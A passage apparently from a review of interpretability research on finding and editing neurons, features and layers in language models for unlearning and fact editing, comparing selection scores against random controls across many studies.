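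The main weakness of Activations was that it damaged other memories. When neurons were deleted using Activations, the smaller Pythia lost about 4 percentage points on the target passage for every point it lost on other passages, compared with about 14 using integrated gradients. None of the five scores used a retain set, so a relative score might have done better. Related passages were also hard to separate. In GPT2-XL, deleting the neurons selected with Hard Concrete for one postal address made the model forget parts of other addresses.

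Every method picked the same share of neurons from each layer, so the random sets were matched by layer, though not by activation or weight size. The researchers excluded the lowest layer because deletions there harmed all the memorised passages.

### Choosing neurons to edit instead of delete

Activation scores did better in *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024), which changed the chosen neurons less drastically. The researchers wanted GPT-J-6B to forget email addresses it had memorised. They changed a neuron's output weight vector so that it no longer favoured a token from the address. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by comparing it with the vector, moved the unwanted token far down the ranking, and converted the result back into an output vector.

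The experiment compared five ways of choosing the neurons. The forgetting score below combines how unlikely the unwanted addresses became with how many other memorised addresses the model could still produce. The resistance score measures how well the edited model withstood attempts to recover an address from its internal states. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| How they chose the neurons | Forgetting | Resistance |
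| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Output vector favours the token | 22.4 | 29.2 |
| Highest activation | 68.8 | 81.8 |
| Largest gradient | 71.1 | 78.2 |
| High activation, then output vector | 75.2 | 84.2 |

The best rule was to take the 100 most active neurons in a layer and edit up to 30 of them, starting with those whose output vectors most favoured the token. It makes sense to combine the two measures because activation shows which neurons are contributing on this prompt and the output vector shows what they contribute.

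Ashuach and colleagues ran this comparison on the data split they had used to tune the method. Across six other splits, the full method's forgetting score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The 2.3-point difference between activation and gradients is therefore too small to show which is better.

Zeroing the neurons instead of editing them gave a forgetting score of 11.2 for one neuron and 14.3 for two. With five, the score was 0, because the model could no longer reproduce any of the addresses it was supposed to keep. A neuron usually supports more than one token, so an edit aimed at a single token does less harm when the choice of neuron is imperfect.

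## Do neurons belong to one task?

Some neurons come close to serving only one task, especially for broad categories such as a language. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron's activity on one task is weak evidence that it belongs to that task. Neurons may still be good units for study and editing, because small sets of them can control a specific behaviour.

### Three features in two neurons

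A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as whether the text is in French. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, where a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* points out that Gemma-2 2B has roughly 240,000 neurons but was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which probably contain far more than 240,000 facts. It also cites Elhage and colleagues (2022), who showed that a layer of N neurons in a toy network can represent many more than N features.

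Suppose a layer has two neurons and uses them for three features:

| Feature in the text | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect French by multiplying the first activation by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, then adding the results. The sum is 1 for French and −0.5 for Python or chess, so a positive sum indicates French. Similar sums detect the other two features. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If all three occur at once, the activations cancel and every sum is zero.

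Neuron 2 has a mean absolute activation of 0.87 on both French text and text about chess, so its French score is high but the ratio of the two scores is 1. Deleting it leaves French and chess with identical activations, so the model can no longer distinguish them. Neuron 1 looks like a Python neuron because it is twice as active on Python as on French or chess. Deleting it removes Python but also weakens the signals for French and chess by a quarter. No set of neurons can be deleted to remove French while leaving chess intact.

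Real gated neurons can resemble neuron 2. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, note that a strongly active gated neuron roughly multiplies its two inputs, g and u. Since

g × u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

the product is large and positive when g + u is large, and large and negative when g − u is large. The sum and the difference respond to nearly unrelated patterns in the text, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. Mean absolute activation merges the two. Averaging the positive and negative activations separately would keep them apart and still prevent them from cancelling.

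### Neurons for one language

The best-known evidence for specialised neurons comes from multilingual models. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through LLaMA-2. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens in each language on which it was active. They divided each share by the sum of all seven to get q_1 to q_7, and computed the entropy:

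LAPE = −(q_1 log q_1 + q_2 log q_2 + … + q_7 log q_7)

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. It is 0 for a neuron that is active in only one language, 0.69 for one that is equally active in two and inactive in the rest, and 1.95 for one that is equally active in all seven. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest values. They also required each neuron to be active often enough in at least one language, which in the 70-billion-parameter model meant on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens. This rules out a neuron that responds to only a few French words, however specific it is.

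In gated layers, they count a neuron as active when its gate value is positive. Rescaling the neuron doesn't change the gate's sign, and that sign isn't arbitrary, unlike the sign of the whole activation.

They then switched off each language's neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 grade its answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
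| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

For each language, removing its own neurons did the most harm, and removing random neurons did very little. But removing the Spanish neurons harmed French almost as much as removing the French ones. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) explains that LAPE counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to all of them if its entropy is low enough.

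A stricter control would have taken the random neurons from the same layers as the language neurons. About 7,000 of the roughly 23,000 language neurons were in the second layer, while most middle layers had about 100 each.

Tang and colleagues also applied the same entropy formula to mean activation instead of activation frequency. This is the closest test here of whether average activation can identify specialised neurons, and mean activation did worse than frequency. In the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, switching off the "Indonesian" neurons it selected also harmed Spanish. A few tokens with extreme activations may have distorted the averages, whereas frequency gives every token equal weight. However, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that its results depend heavily on the chosen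 thresholds.

It is also unclear whether these neurons represent languages. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave models the same Hindi sentences in Hindi script and in Latin letters. LAPE selected almost entirely different neurons for the two versions. The neurons for Hindi in Latin letters didn't match those for English either. Shuffling the words within sentences changed the selection much less. A researcher who deleted the "Hindi neurons" found with ordinary Hindi text might therefore leave the model able to write Hindi in Latin letters.

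### Neurons for law

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, looked for legal neurons in seven open models with up to about 20 billion parameters. They used three sets of legal questions, covering Chinese, US and Swiss law, and tests of maths, medicine, physical common sense and translation for comparison. They counted attention units as neurons, scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the correct answer's probability, and set the top 0.5% for each test to zero.

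In most cases, removing the chosen neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of random neurons reduced it much less. The first two rows below show this pattern, and the last two show exceptions.

| Model and test | Intact | Chosen neurons off | Random neurons off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, Chinese law | 68.4% | 0.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, common sense | 87.5% | 0.8% | 84.1% |
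| Qwen3-8B, Swiss law | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, common sense | 11.2% | 23.1% | 38.9% |

The common-sense questions have two options, so guessing would score 50%. A model that scores 0.8% has probably stopped giving answers in a form that the test can score. The intact GPT-OSS-20B also scored far below chance, and switching off random neurons more than tripled its score. These accuracies therefore reflect the format of the answers as well as knowledge of the subject.

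Switching off one task's neurons and testing the model on the other tasks gives better evidence of specialisation. Both Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B mostly kept their performance on the other tasks, but the two Qwen3 models' performance collapsed on nearly every task.

Some neurons ranked in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks, which would almost never happen by chance. They made up 37% of each task's list in Llama-3.1-8B (2,055 of 5,570), 6% in Qwen3-8B (316 of 5,529) and none in GPT-OSS-20B. When Onami and colleagues left these shared neurons switched on, the damage was mostly limited to the chosen task in all seven models. So in Qwen3-8B, a small part of each list seems to have caused most of the damage to other tasks. Switching off only those 316 neurons would test this.

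Excluding general-purpose neurons, as Shi and colleagues also did, works only if the comparison tasks are varied enough. Otherwise, neurons that serve a format shared by several tasks could be mistaken for neurons specific to a subject. The legal, medical and common-sense tests are all multiple-choice, while the maths and translation tests are not. In four models, the neurons for the legal tests overlapped substantially with those for medicine and common sense, so some of them may be for choosing between options rather than for law. Format can't explain all the overlap, though, because in GPT-OSS-20B the legal neurons overlapped with those for maths and medicine instead.

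### Neurons linked to false answers

*H-Neurons* proposed that a few neurons are responsible for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) retested this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They asked each question ten times and kept only those the model always answered correctly or always got wrong. They then trained a sparse classifier, which ignores most of its inputs, to tell the two groups apart using the neurons' contributions.

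The classifier needed no more than 9 of the 348,160 neurons. In Gemma, it reached an AUC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, where guessing would score 0.5. A few neurons can therefore be enough to detect false answers. The evidence that they cause them is much weaker:

| Model and questions | Accuracy, intact | Chosen neurons off | Random neurons off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia (9 neurons) | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
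| MedGemma 4B, biomedical (7 neurons) | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

In Cavus and colleagues' experiments, modifying random neurons from the same layers hurt performance on trivia more than half as much as modifying the chosen neurons. On biomedical questions, it changed accuracy by twice as much, in the opposite direction. They conclude that random neurons don't reproduce the chosen neurons' effect, but the significance test they report compares modifying the chosen neurons with leaving the model intact, not with modifying random ones.

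Switching these neurons off lowered accuracy, which is also surprising because accuracy should have risen if the neurons caused false answers. One possible reason is that the classifier also selects neurons that indicate a correct answer.

The selection was partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were closely correlated with neurons that were not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a sparse classifier tends to keep one and drop the rest. No neuron was selected for all three sets. But the classifier trained on trivia also worked on biomedical questions, with an AUC of 0.87, so the signal carries over between subjects even when the selected neurons differ.

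### Specialised neurons may not be the important ones

Even a specialised neuron may contribute little. Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that in image classifiers, a unit's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to how much performance fell when the unit was removed. A unit that responds to many classes can matter to all of them, while removing a selective unit may have little effect if other units can do the same job.

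Verma and colleagues found something similar in language models. Text generation depended most on units that LAPE selected both before and after changes such as shuffling the words. It depended less on units whose activity reflected similarities between related languages. This is only indirect evidence about selectivity, because all these units were already associated with languages.

By contrast, when Siam and colleagues pruned the neurons most specific to each model's speciality, the models soon failed, though those neurons may also have had unusually large activations.

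### Are sparse features more precise?

If features are spread over several neurons, editing the features directly may be better. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction that can involve many neurons. In the two-neuron example, removing the component along the French direction would erase French and leave three quarters of the signal for Python and chess.

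*The Knowledge Microscope* compares ablating features with ablating neurons in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. To ablate a feature, the researchers set it to zero, rebuilt the activations from the remaining features and put them back into the model. Ablating the best type of feature reduced the probability of a correct factual answer by about 85%, 1.9 times the effect of ablating neurons. But those features came from the running state, which also contains the output of earlier layers. Features computed from the neurons' own activations had a slightly smaller effect. Errors in rebuilding the activations may also have caused some of the damage.

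The researchers also tested how specific the units were by taking the features and neurons associated with five kinds of fact and varying the share of inputs that concerned those facts. The features' activations rose with that share, but the neurons were clearly active even when no inputs concerned those facts, as superposition would predict.

In a deletion test, researchers taught the models about 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, then tried to erase those facts using neurons or features.

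| Result after erasure | Neurons | Features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private facts the model no longer gave | 65% | 80% |
| The same, with the question reworded | 25% | 70% |
| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | 20% | 70% |

The feature method did much better than the neuron method, especially at sparing unrelated knowledge. But the neuron method deleted whole output weight vectors, while the feature method deleted only selected weights within them, so some of the advantage may come from making smaller edits. Choosing individual weights with another score would be a useful control.

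Features also depend on the autoencoder. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word. Deleting one usually lowered the model's score for that word. But with one family of autoencoders, the word returned to near its original rank at least 96% of the time. Features from two other families were harder to replace, and the difference remained when the researchers compared families on the same model. Two researchers using different autoencoders could therefore disagree about whether a model needs a feature.

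### The case for staying with neurons

Researchers at the AI lab Transluce and Stanford University argue that neurons performed badly in earlier comparisons partly because of how people selected them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They set all other neurons to their mean activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right form remained:

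faithfulness = (preference with the chosen neurons − preference with none) / (preference of the intact model − preference with none)

If the intact model scores the right form 5 points above the wrong one, and a model with every neuron set to its mean scores it 1 point above, a set of neurons that gives a 3-point gap has a faithfulness of 0.5.

Two changes made the neurons competitive. Earlier studies had used the entries of the feed-forward layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the necessary sets about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a score that is related to layer-wise relevance propagation and needs only one backward pass. RelP multiplies each activation by a gradient, but treats steps such as normalisation as fixed multipliers when computing that gradient.

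With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the preference. This matched the results with sparse autoencoders. Single neurons could also have large effects. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing one neuron's activation usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

These results show that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that they do nothing else. The tests didn't measure the effect on unrelated tasks, so all 200 neurons could be polysemantic. The main risk in deleting a skill is damaging other abilities that use the same neurons. Chang and colleagues had this problem when they deleted the neurons for one memorised address and damaged the model's memory of other addresses.

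Shabalin and Piotrowski found more direct evidence that some neurons are meaningful units. They studied transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a whole feed-forward layer. In the late layers of several models, over half of the feature activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. When they trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times also matched a single neuron this closely. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the features that matched a known group of addition neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

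Neurons did worse on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 word pairs. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right pair 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Features that matched single neurons were also rare in early layers. Ranking neurons may therefore work better for a broad skill that depends on late layers than for a particular phrase or fact.

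A neuron's strongest activations had about as consistent a meaning as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones were more mixed in meaning. Mean absolute activation includes both, so many weak activations on unrelated text can raise a neuron's score. Counting only the tokens on which a neuron is among the 50 or so most active in its layer might give a ranking more specific to the task.

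## Is the place where a behaviour is found the best place to change it?

The place where a behaviour is found is often not the best place to change it. A behaviour can depend on one part of a model and still be easy to change in another, because later layers can add to or cancel what earlier layers produce. In several experiments, changing random parts of a model worked about as well as changing the parts that a localisation method had picked. The choice of which parts to change may matter more for how robust the change is, since some edits that look successful fail when someone rewords the question or trains the model further.

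### Finding a fact in one layer and editing it in another

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, worked with 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. They located each fact with causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record what each feed-forward layer produces. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
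2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers at one token, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

They then used ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one layer's matrix of output weight vectors, to make the model give a false answer. They measured success as a share of the largest possible rise in the false answer's probability p:

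edit success = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

In GPT-J, edits to a fact did not work better in layers with large tracing effects, which are taken as a sign that the model stores the fact there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

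The choice of layer matters less than these percentages suggest. Edits had an average success of 99% at layer 6 and over 96% in every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer. No localisation method can predict success well when almost every edit succeeds, so tracing's poor predictions don't mean it pointed to the wrong layers.

Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, such as erasing a fact. Tracing results did predict success when the task was to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise, which closely resembles tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

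This may be because the running state is a sum of contributions from different layers. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle" whenever a prompt mentions the Space Needle, and an edit to layer 12 adds 6 to the score for "Rome" on the same prompts. The edit would change the model's answer to "Rome" without removing the original fact, because layer 5 would still add 3 to the score for "Seattle". Tracing correctly finds layer 5, but an edit to any layer that can detect the subject and affect the answer can override it.

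Tracing may still identify a suitable region on average. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested this on models that generate text by filling in blanks in almost any order rather than from left to right. They edited 500 facts at a time in each group of four neighbouring layers and compared the success rates with the tracing scores. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

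Poor localisation probably doesn't explain the low figure. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on deletion, ranked Dream's layers almost exactly as tracing did (a correlation of 0.98 for each). But edits still worked in later layers, where the tracing scores had already dropped.

The figure of 0.98 doesn't contradict the earlier result either, because the two studies correlate different things. Hase and colleagues compared facts within one layer, while Park and Jo compared layers after averaging over facts. Tracing could correctly show that early layers suit most facts without showing which facts need a different layer. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them all.

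Even in a good location, an edit's success depends heavily on how it is made. In LLaDA, edits succeeded 92% of the time for new answers one token long and 27% of the time for those four tokens long. Park and Jo had optimised the edits with every blank empty, but the model fills the blanks one by one, so it has to continue from half-finished answers. When they included half-finished answers in the optimisation, success on four-token answers rose to 73% in the same layers. The same number of extra optimisation steps without those answers raised it only to 39%.

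### Neurons that change probabilities but not answers

A neuron is a much more precise location than a layer. Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find "knowledge neurons" for particular facts. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar in BERT. Grammar is a cleaner test than facts because a phrase such as "those horses" has an obvious wrong counterpart, "that horses".

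The method found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words. Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less likely, along with words the researchers hadn't used in the search, such as "both" and "several". This is a successful localisation by the usual standards, but suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by only 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points across four grammar tests. Niu and colleagues also cite tests of factual edits by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

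A large fall in probability often leaves the answer unchanged. Zeroing the neurons that Dai and colleagues identified lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average. If the right word has a probability of 0.60 and its closest rival has 0.10, a 29% fall leaves the right word at 0.43, still far ahead. Someone who wants to remove a fact should therefore measure how many answers change as well as how far the probabilities move.

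Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons track which words tend to occur together, and that this shouldn't be called "knowledge".

ROME changes answers much more reliably, but its edits can be narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". We would expect this if each edit had added a new response to one wording and left the old association in place.

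### Does strengthening a language's neurons help?

Tang and colleagues found that switching off a language's neurons damages a model's answers in that language. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether boosting or training the same neurons improves the answers, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in other languages. During the test, they set the target language's neurons to fixed values taken from Wikipedia text in that language.

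The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 with neurons selected by LAPE, the entropy score that Tang and colleagues introduced. "High" is the 90th percentile of each neuron's activations.

| Language | Unchanged | Set to mean | Set to high | Set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |

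The largest gain was 0.4 points. Results on a question-answering test varied more. Setting the Chinese neurons to their mean activations cut the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10% when LAPE had chosen the neurons, and raised it to 61% when another activation statistic had chosen them.

Training the neurons didn't help either. Accuracy in Vietnamese was 80.1% or 80.2% whether Mondal and colleagues trained the English neurons, the Vietnamese ones or both, and training random neurons gave similar results. But this is a weak test of the selection, because every run also trained the attention layers and the final classifier, which may have left little room for improvement from training the neurons.

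The contrast with Tang and colleagues' results may arise because a model can need certain neurons to write Hindi and still do badly on Hindi tests for another reason, such as having seen few examples of careful argument in Hindi. Deleting a neuron shows that a skill depends on it, but not that the neuron limits the skill.

### Does unlearning have to happen where the model learned?

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether a score based on mean absolute activation is a good way to choose neurons for unlearning. They tried to make two models forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They scored every output weight vector and trained only the top 10% to make the unwanted answers less likely.

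One of the scores, from Chang and colleagues, was mean absolute activation times output length, scaled within each layer. Two others, MemFlex and WAGLE, use gradients. Stronger unlearning removes more of the unwanted answers but also more of everything else. Lee and colleagues therefore plotted what each model retained against what it forgot and measured the area under the curve, with a larger area being better.

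| How they chose the output vectors | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activation × output length | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection did best in both models. In Llama its lead over the activation score is hardly larger than the variation between random draws (0.005), but in OLMo2 the lead is 40 times that variation. Random selection also did best on a second measure, how well the models have forgotten once their general usefulness has dropped by 5%.

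These scores might simply have missed the right vectors. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go:

1. They trained a model on the answers to keep, updating all its weights.
2. They picked a random 10% of the output vectors and trained only those on the answers to forget.
3. They made the model unlearn these answers by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

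Two models, four unlearning methods and two measures gave 16 comparisons. The true location did better in 9 and the wrong location in 7, and no difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Each result averages only five runs, so the comparisons would have detected a large advantage but could have missed a small one.

It seems odd that changing the wrong vectors should work at all. A small example helps. Suppose step 2 adds a vector d to neuron 1's output vector, and neuron 1 has an activation of 2 on the question to forget. The layer's output changes by 2d. If neuron 2 has an activation of 1 on the same question, subtracting 2d from its output vector cancels the change exactly:

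2 × d − 1 × 2d = 0

On this question, the result is the same as removing d from neuron 1. On a reworded question, neuron 1 might still be at 2 while neuron 2 drops to 0.5. Their contributions then sum to 2d − d = d, so half of the planted effect returns. Removing d from neuron 1 would have prevented the effect from returning on any input.

A change in the wrong place can therefore pass an ordinary test of forgetting and still be fragile. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention, but they didn't retrain the models to see whether the answers came back.

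### Changes that last longer in some layers

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether edits last, and they argue that location matters if researchers target the layers that look up a fact. In their account, a model recalls a fact in two stages. Some feed-forward layers look up the fact, for example that an athlete plays basketball, and add it to the running state. Other parts then extract the fact and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods measure effects on the answer, so they tend to favour the parts that extract the fact. An edit there leaves the fact in the running state, so the model can still use it to answer another form of question.

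To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the running state after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then trained only selected parts of three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to change the sport each model gives for 16 or 64 athletes.

Next they retrained the models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited only in the lookup layers. After the edits guided by causal tracing, classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. Only the edits to the lookup layers still worked well when the questions were multiple-choice.

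This is decent evidence that the choice of layers affects how durable an edit is, and Guo and colleagues report the same conclusion when they include randomly chosen feed-forward layers in the comparison. It also fits Hase and colleagues' result, since causal tracing was a poor guide in both studies. But the advantage nearly disappeared when the task was to change the sport of every player in one sport. The relearning test was informative for only one of the tasks, because on the others the models relearned either too easily or hardly at all, whichever parts had been edited. Guo and colleagues also selected whole layers, so their study doesn't show that ranking the neurons within a layer would help.

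Guo and colleagues also discuss Hong and colleagues (2024), whose ConceptVectors benchmark tests for traces of knowledge that a model was supposed to have forgotten. Existing unlearning methods left such traces. Hong and colleagues tried to target the feed-forward layers that contained them, but found no method that removed the traces unless their location was already known.

### Planting personal data in known weights

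In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the details of invented people. They controlled which weights could store each person's data, so the location was known, and tested whether the data resurfaced.

The researchers split 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, spread over most of the model. When a training text contained someone's personal data, only the weights of that person's group changed. Ordinary text in the same training run changed all the weights, which kept the models' general abilities intact. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough of the data to be useful.

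Three of the groups then served as the forget set and three as the retain set, so the data to forget occupied 15% of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods:

- SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely.
- AlphaEdit changes the output weight vectors in a few early-to-middle layers, while trying to leave other facts alone.
- MemFlex uses gradients to find modules that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set, and trains only those.

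They also built OracleGrad, which is given the true location and changes only the weights there. It uses simple training to make the unwanted answers less likely and the wanted ones more likely.

They measured precision by how often a method changed a weight from the planted set more than one from outside it. A method that ignores the location scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. They tried several ways to measure the change, including whether it reversed what the planting had done, and used each method's best result. The table shows results for email addresses. "Still right" is the percentage of tokens in the unwanted addresses that the model still predicted correctly, and the last column gives the change in score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam.

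| Method | Precision, 1B | Still right, 1B | Precision, 7B | Still right, 7B | MMLU, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 0.500 | 37.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 0.500 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 0.512 | 9.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 0.911 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

None of the existing methods targeted the planted weights much more often than chance. SimNPO's 0.515 was the best score for email addresses, and no method exceeded 0.516 for birth cities, phone numbers or driver's licences. SimNPO still suppressed most of the unwanted data, but the larger model lost much of its general knowledge.

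In the 7B model, MemFlex forgot as much as OracleGrad despite having no precision, lost as little on MMLU and still predicted every token of the retained data correctly. But the probability it gave to the retained answers fell to almost zero, compared with 99.9% for OracleGrad. The correct tokens were only just the most likely ones, so counting correct tokens hid most of the damage.

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the data. They fine-tuned each model to answer personal questions about other people, then asked up to 200 times for the details of the 100 people whose data should have been removed. A person's data counted as leaked if it appeared even once. Many email addresses resurfaced after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad.

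There were exceptions. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, although its changes were barely more precise than chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. Precision may help to make forgetting last, but it evidently isn't the only way to do so.

### Can both results be right?

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the true location, while Boglioni and colleagues found a large one. The two results may be compatible, because only Boglioni and colleagues attacked their models after unlearning. As in the example with two neurons, a change elsewhere can cancel a fact on the original question but fail under other conditions. Guo and colleagues' relearning results suggest the same.

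But LACUNA lacks the control that made Lee and colleagues' experiment so informative. OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its training objective and the number of weights it changes, as well as in their location. Boglioni and colleagues don't report what happens when the same simple training changes a random 15% of the weights. If that version also forgot cleanly and resisted the attack, the true location would not explain OracleGrad's success. It would be just as useful to retrain Lee and colleagues' models after unlearning, to see whether the answers return more easily when the change was in the wrong place.

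Both studies also made storage local by design. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight, so a fact may have no compact location. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start. That may be more practical than searching for it afterwards, but it would take many weights, since 2% of them was too little even for a modest set of profiles.

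LACUNA's scores are also a poor measure of methods that rank neurons. Its planted weights are scattered at random, so nearly every neuron contains some of them, and each group has about 5% of a typical neuron's weights. A method that selects whole neurons and changes all their weights equally would score about 0.5 however well it chose. Chang and colleagues' test suits such methods better because it planted sentences in whole output weight vectors. In early tests, Boglioni and colleagues assigned each group whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised the data about equally well. A full version of that design, with random neurons as a control, would be a much better test of rankings like mean absolute activation.

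### Locations that go out of date

A location that is right when a researcher finds it can also be wrong by the time training ends. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this change in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They searched for circuits, the sets of connected weight matrices that a task depends on, at many points during fine-tuning. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in how strongly each connection affected the model's output.

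The circuits changed a good deal, even for tasks the models could already do well, and attention parts changed more than feed-forward parts. A selection of attention units would therefore go out of date sooner than a selection of neurons, although Chen and colleagues tracked whole matrices, not the ranking of neurons inside them.

They then located the 800 matrices most important for arithmetic before training, and trained only those. This gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but training 800 random matrices with the same balance of attention and feed-forward parts worked about as well. The benefit seems to have come from changing fewer parts, which may also explain some of OracleGrad's success.

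Modifying the located parts worked slightly better for unlearning. The table covers two tasks: hazardous biology, which is mostly factual knowledge, and copying a pattern from earlier in the text, which depends mainly on attention. Forgetting is the error rate on the unwanted task, and the last column is accuracy on a separate set of science questions.

| Unwanted ability | Parts trained | Forgetting | Retained accuracy |
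| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Pattern copying | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Pattern copying | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Pattern copying | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

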